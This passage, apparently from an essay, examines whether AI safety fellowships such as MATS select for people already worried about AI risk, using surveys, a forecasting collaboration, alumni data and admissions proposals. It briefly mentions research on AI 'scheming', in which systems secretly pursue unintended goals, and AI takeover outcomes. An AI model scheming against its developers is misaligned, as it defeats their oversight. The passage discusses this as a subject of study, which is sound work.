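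Public statements are even less reliable, because people choose whether to make them. In September 2026 the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. A colleague who thought the chance was 0.1% would have had less reason to say so publicly, and journalists would have had less reason to report it.

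Critics have also questioned who answers AI Impacts' surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In some, for example, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam responded but regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

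Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers are worried about extinction. She also said her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

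A response rate of 10% leaves room for a large error. If researchers who didn't reply were half as likely as those who did to put the risk at 10% or more, the true share in 2024 would be 28% rather than 51%. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at conferences, and nobody knows whether including more of their employees would have raised or lowered the share.

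Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Portfolio mentions another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Someone can put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, so the two results are compatible.

AI researchers may also have become more worried since December 2024. At that time, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI development slowed down, and another 34% preferred that it speed up. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend. But if researchers' risk estimates have also risen, the gap between researchers and the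 field's leaders is smaller today than the table shows.

### Field's survey of knowledge and concern

If insiders worry more because they know more, people who understand AI safety's ideas should be more worried than people who don't. Field looked for this pattern in survey responses from 111 AI experts. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for the conference NeurIPS. About 100 were doctoral students, and around 20 were LinkedIn contacts. The safety researchers came mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, which also funded the survey.

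Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, both on five-point scales. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people). Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation).

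A handful of safety researchers may account for much of the negative correlation Field found between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated. On that statement, they averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. If so, at most one can have agreed with the statement. They also know the field's terms because they work in it. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and the standard deviation of that score was 1.3, the correlation across the whole sample would be roughly −0.15 even if knowledge and concern were unrelated within each group. That is about two thirds of the correlation Field found.

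Whatever its size, the relationship has at least three possible explanations. Field prefers the first, that learning about AI safety raises concern, and suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Field's experiment provides little support for this explanation. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect.

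The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and nobody read for more than a few minutes. The 24 who left early may have included those who found the passage silly, so even a short survey may filter out skeptics.

Concern could instead lead researchers to learn the arguments, if only those already uneasy about AI look them up. The follow-up of BlueDot Impact's 2022 course fits this explanation, since most participants who later worked in AI safety had wanted to do so before the first session.

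A third trait might also cause both knowledge of AI safety and concern about risk. Field cites researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing AI systems, and a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. Someone who enjoys thought experiments may both learn about instrumental convergence and find it convincing. This would also explain why the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic could take that result as a sign that people worry because they don't understand how AI systems work. The evidence for that explanation is about as strong as the evidence that sceptics doubt the risk because they don't know about AI safety.

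Researchers could survey the same people twice, perhaps a year apart, to test whether knowledge raises concern, concern leads people to learn more, or a third trait produces both. If knowledge in the first survey predicted a later rise in concern, learning would probably be the cause. If early concern predicted later learning, the second explanation would be more likely. If neither predicted a change in the other but the two remained correlated, a third trait would be more likely.

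### Sceptics who stayed for eight weeks

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, sceptics heard the kind of arguments that doubters miss when they leave a reading group early. Although the institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, its final results cover only 11 people in each group.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics from the 2022 tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they wanted people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject.

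The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The table gives their estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

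| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments or the public to AI risk. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The sixth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, so their estimate fell partly because of how the question defined catastrophe.

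The definition covered only extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded a world in which AI systems permanently ruled over billions of people, which the summit's survey would count. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon disaster might come and how complete it would be.

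After the sceptics had spent eight weeks engaging with the arguments, unfamiliarity can't easily explain their doubts. However, they had already kept their estimates below 1% in a tournament where people argued about the same risks, so anyone who was easy to persuade was less likely to qualify as a sceptic. A typical student on an introductory course might change their estimate much more.

The tournament itself had a wider mix of participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that there too, neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. But the researchers couldn't make everyone keep arguing, and one participant noticed that team discussions tailed off.

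Some of the sceptics were less dismissive than one would guess from their estimates. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. They sound like Bea, and a programme that selected on willingness to act might admit them.

Participants in both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. Learning from peers in this way is often sensible, since a well-informed colleague's worry is some evidence of danger. But in a field where most people are worried, it can make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If 50 colleagues each raise their estimates partly because the other 49 are worried, an outsider who treats the estimates as 50 separate judgements will count some of the same evidence many times.

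### What one-off surveys leave out

To work out how much of the gap between new students' and staff members' estimates comes from selection, a researcher needs to know what the people who stayed believed when they started.

Suppose 100 students begin a course with an average estimate of 10%. Thirty of them eventually get jobs in the field, and their average is now 25%. If those thirty averaged 16% at the start, selection accounts for six of the 15 points, and the other nine come from people changing their minds. If they averaged 24% at the start, selection accounts for 14 points and people changing their minds for only one. Someone who surveys this year's students and this year's staff would get 10% and 25% in both cases. Nobody has published the starting average of those later hired for any route into AI safety. Even if someone did, some of the later change would come from news and colleagues'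 opinions rather than from the arguments.

These surveys also can't show whose estimates are right, because how strongly insiders were selected for their beliefs doesn't determine whether those beliefs are correct. Forecasts of nearer events offer a partial check. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is some evidence of the specialists' knowledge, but it is only one question, and predicting how fast AI improves doesn't require being right about whether it will kill people.

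The two groups in the adversarial collaboration also made forecasts about dozens of events that could happen by 2030. Once the outcomes are known, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to compare the groups' accuracy, but it leaves open how much accuracy on the 2030 questions should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

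## Arguments for and against admitting people who doubt the risk

Nobody knows how much of the field's concern about risk comes from selection, but programmes have to choose fellows anyway. Even a programme that has nothing against disagreement can have good reasons to prefer applicants who take catastrophic risk seriously. It has few places, its graduates can do harm as well as good, and nobody can supervise most of their work closely.

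### Who will stay and who can be trusted

For summer 2026, MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, as well as housing and office space. If 80% of believers and 50% of doubters stayed in the field afterwards, the stipend and computing alone would cost $33,750 for each believer who stayed and $54,000 for each doubter who stayed. Doubters who stayed would have to be 1.6 times as useful as believers who stayed for this spending to produce equal value per dollar.

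These retention rates are invented, because no programme seems to have published retention rates by belief. Believers may not stay longer. Callum, who puts the risk at 60%, would leave if good news cut his estimate to 2%. Ruth puts it at 0.5% but would stay as long as the problems interested her. Programmes can also look for commitment more directly. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, though that is easier to say after the programme.

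Trust is a better reason to consider beliefs. If a tester reports that an AI model has no dangerous abilities, her manager can't easily tell whether she searched thoroughly or stopped early. The mission-matching model implies that she will search harder if she values the result. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary might also treat security rules as a formality. But a worried tester can be careless too, and programmes are poor judges of mission alignment. In the unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions, mentors' ratings of alignment correlated with their ratings of skill. If mentors can't separate the two after weeks of working with a fellow, someone reading an application probably can't either.

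Defenders of selection can also argue that a hospital need not hire people who doubt disease. This justifies turning away an applicant who thinks AI safety research is pointless and would do it badly. But many informed doubters are more like a good epidemiologist who thinks a particular epidemic is unlikely this decade. A hospital could still employ her to prepare for it, and would be foolish to reject her because of her forecast. The analogy is also limited because doctors see disease every day, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

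### Graduates who make AI more powerful

Some people in AI safety worry that training programmes supply staff for capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. MATS replied in May 2023 that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates.

MATS also described how it deterred people with other motives. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety and effective altruism channels, paid much less than an industry internship, and required applicants to know the field's basic ideas. These barriers probably discourage careerists like Viktor, who only wants the job, but they also make an informed doubter outside the community less likely to hear about the programme.

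MATS's boldest claim was that adding one typical scholar to safety work is worth adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy problems left. It gave no calculation, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. A pessimist might claim the reverse, that one capabilities researcher undoes the work of ten safety researchers.

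The 2024 MATS survey gives some idea of how many graduates take each path. Seventy-two alumni of its first four programmes replied, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships making AI systems safe, 29% did such research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. MATS listed two others working on capabilities who replied too late to be included in these figures.

Even these three are hard to classify. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the main stage of training a large model. Another combined pretraining with alignment research there, and the third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups". The blurred line between safety and capabilities work also comes up in the show notes for *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd.

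People who left for capabilities work may have been less likely to reply. If a tenth of the remaining 83 or so alumni were in such jobs, the total would be about 11 out of 157, or 7%. If three quarters of all alumni did safety work, there would be roughly ten alumni in safety for each one in capabilities. The pessimist would say the harm and the good roughly cancel out, while on MATS's own ratio the good would be at least fifty times the harm. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much harm a capabilities researcher does, which no alumni survey can measure.

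A 2025 survey doesn't help much. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS, 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort were at AI safety organisations and 100% were at companies building the most advanced AI. Most respondents must therefore be in both categories, and the analysis doesn't separate safety jobs at those companies from other jobs.

None of these figures shows whether doubters take capabilities jobs more often than believers do. Believers have their own reason to take them. If Callum thinks dangerous AI is coming soon, he may join a careful company to help it build the technology first. Rejecting Ruth would not prevent that. A programme that worries about capabilities work could instead ask applicants which jobs they would refuse, although Viktor would again know which answer the programme wanted.

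Keeping the field small can also let AI companies outgrow it. *AI safety undervalues founders* mentions an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" on the grounds that rapid growth would dilute the field's quality. The leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a company would be 8 to 27 times its original size.

### What doubters could add

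People who share an assumption may all overlook the same mistake. Suppose each of ten believers has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw in a safety argument. If they check it independently, the group has a 65% chance of finding the flaw. But if they all skip the same step because the conclusion seems obvious, the group's chance stays at 10%, the same as for one believer. Adding a doubter with a 30% chance of noticing the flaw would raise it to 37%.

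Transformer describes a group of researchers who had this worry about studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The researchers compared these studies with research on ape language 50 years ago and warned that people worried about AI may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour. Most papers claiming such behaviour, they noted, come from a small, overlapping set of authors. They still took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it. A doubter could make the opposite mistake and explain away a real warning, so a team would benefit most from having both doubters and people who are worried.

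In 2023, MATS's critics raised a related concern, that newcomers would defer to their mentors. MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", made them write a research plan that named the threat they were addressing, and housed people from different research groups together. Several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged, which suggests that deference had limits. But one alumnus in the 2024 survey said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Learning a field this way is efficient, but it also passes the field's mistakes on to newcomers.

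Outsiders can also bring knowledge the field lacks. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain AI models by examining their internal workings. They say the newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and so "rediscover" existing methods. A fellow trained in language processing could save a team months of duplicated work, whatever she believes about the risk. This is strictly an argument for admitting experts rather than doubters, but a programme that requires applicants to be concerned about the risk already will lose many experts who have never heard the case for concern.

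Experienced professionals already find it hard to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

A strict test of commitment might also have excluded some people who later became prominent. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Asya Bergal that at university he expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". He nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but spent a year on AI safety internships to find out more, and stayed in the field. Bergal chose his story because it ended well, and Nanda was undecided rather than opposed. He had also been reading LessWrong since he was 14.

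Admitting doubters would also make later agreement more informative. Suppose 20 of 120 fellows start with risk estimates below 1%, and eight of them are above 5% by the end. Outsiders could learn more from those eight than from the 100 who arrived worried, although new friends and job prospects might explain some of the change. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view the field with the suspicion you have "about someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A programme that could show it had admitted people who disagreed would have a good answer to that suspicion.

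Admitting a few doubters to each cohort would not remove most of the insularity that Transformer describes. The field relies on a small circle of funders, researchers often publish on their own forums, and colleagues live with and date each other in a few cities. Some of this insularity saves time. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, said it was "so much easier" to hire someone he already knew. Some strong criticism also comes from inside the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided".

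### When disagreement improves decisions

In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) modelled an organisation with a decision maker, who knows which project looks best and picks one, and an implementer, who carries it out. Each may also have a favourite project. They found that some disagreement is useful because it encourages the decision maker to rely on the evidence and makes her choices more credible, but it also makes the implementer less motivated.

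In a simplified example with invented numbers, a research director must choose project A or B for a researcher. Only she sees the evidence, which is equally likely to favour either project. The project it favours succeeds whenever the researcher carries it out well, and the other succeeds 40% as often. The director is attached to A and values its success 2.5 times as much as B's. The researcher does better work on a project he likes.

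| Researcher | Carries out A well | Carries out B well | Director's choice when the evidence favours B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her attachment to A | 90% | 50% | A | 63% |
| Mildly prefers B | 50% | 90% | B | 70% |
| Strongly prefers B | 20% | 90% | B | 55% |

When the evidence favours B but the researcher shares the director's attachment to A, A still has a 36% chance of success, which gives it an expected value of 0.9 to her. B has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.5, so she ignores the evidence and picks A. If the researcher mildly prefers B, A's chance falls to 20% and its expected value to 0.5, while B's chance rises to 90% and its expected value to 0.9, so she picks B. He doesn't have to argue with her. Landier and colleagues called this "passive resistance" in a 2005 draft. But if he strongly prefers B, he does A so badly that the organisation would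 be better off with a researcher who agreed with her.

Disagreement can also make orders more convincing. A researcher who knows that the director always picks A learns nothing about the evidence from that choice. Once her choices follow the evidence, an instruction to do A is a sign that A is the better project, and he may work harder on it. If this raised the mildly opposed researcher's chance of succeeding at A from 50% to 60%, average success would rise to 75%.

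The director herself would still rather hire the researcher who agrees with her, because he makes her favourite project succeed more often. Averaged over both states of the evidence, he is worth 1.58 to her, compared with 1.08 for the mild dissenter. Directors who choose their own staff may therefore hire too few people who disagree with them, and a funder might reasonably push them to hire more.

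The useful dissenter in this example wants a different project to succeed. Nora Belrose, who worried more about permanent inequality than about an AI takeover, fits that description. Someone who thought both projects were pointless would do both badly and give the director no reason to follow the evidence, so Ruth would be useful only if she cared which research problem the team solved. An impartial director would gain nothing from a dissenter's reluctance, because she would follow the evidence anyway.

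### Ways to change admissions

The table compares five changes a fellowship could make, assuming a round the size of MATS's in summer 2026. The costs are rough guesses. Programmes may have tried some of these changes without publishing the results.

| Proposal | Rough cost | What it could fix | Nearest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide motivation answers from those scoring aptitude | almost nothing | a preference for like-minded applicants | MATS's aptitude score |
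| Ask for the best argument against the applicant's own view | 67 hours to read 804 answers | rewards for reciting the expected conclusion | LSE's question about changing one's mind |
| Reserve six places for informed sceptics | $162,000 in stipends and computing | a lack of doubters among fellows | MATS's special routes for other applicants |
| Pay ten outside critics $5,000 each | $50,000 | mistakes that insiders share | reviews of Carlsmith's report |
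| Record risk estimates without using them | a few hours | ignorance of whether a filter exists | polls at the Harvard lecture |

MATS has come closest to the first proposal. Its aptitude score for people who run experiments gave no points for motivation, though it isn't clear whether the language models that did the scoring could see what applicants wrote about it. In the unsigned *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the score predicts fairly well whom mentors wanted (an AUC of 0.82 across all applicants to that track), but largely because low scorers never reached the mentors. Among 87 applicants who took a separate test designed by Anthropic, the score barely correlated with their test results (0.05), perhaps because all of them already had high aptitude scores. The analysis doesn't show whether this scoring let in more doubters.

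Better selection may also improve research less than its advocates hope. According to the overview of the MATS analysis, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four earlier cohorts, even after MATS partly centralised its reviews.

Asking applicants for a counterargument to their own view would expose Callum's habit of changing the subject when he hears a good one. Ruth would have to give the best case for worrying, and Bea, who puts the risk at 2%, could argue in either direction. A chatbot could write Viktor's answer, so the question would work better in an interview with follow-up questions. It would also favour people who know the literature unless the programme gave everyone the same short text and asked for the best objection to it. A similar question used by the LSE group didn't identify which fellows would become more engaged.

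A separate admissions route can find applicants whom the main score misses. MATS advanced 14 applicants by a special route because of their coding test results, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the usual way, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But scepticism is easier to fake than a coding test result, so if MATS reserved places for doubters, applicants who now put the risk at 30% could start saying 1%. And if only six of 120 fellows were sceptics, most mentors would never work with one.

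Paying outside critics avoids the problem of retention, since they don't need to join the field or even like it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone takes them seriously. One reader laughed at the estimate in Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's report, and eight weeks of paid debate hardly changed the forecasters' estimates. A critic might have more influence by examining one assumption behind a project before a funder pays for it than by writing another essay on whether AI will cause human extinction.

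Recording applicants' risk estimates would show whether a programme was losing doubters, though it wouldn't by itself admit more of them. Suppose 20% of applicants put the risk below 1%. If MATS selected without regard to belief, about 25 of its 126 offers would go to such people, and chance would rarely move that number by more than nine. If only 12 got offers, MATS would have strong evidence of a filter after one round, though it would still have to check whether the doubters had weaker applications. A milder filter, one that cut the number to 20, would take several rounds to detect. Applicants would also have to believe that nobody choosing fellows could see their answers, so an outside researcher should collect the estimates and hold them until the programme had made its offers.
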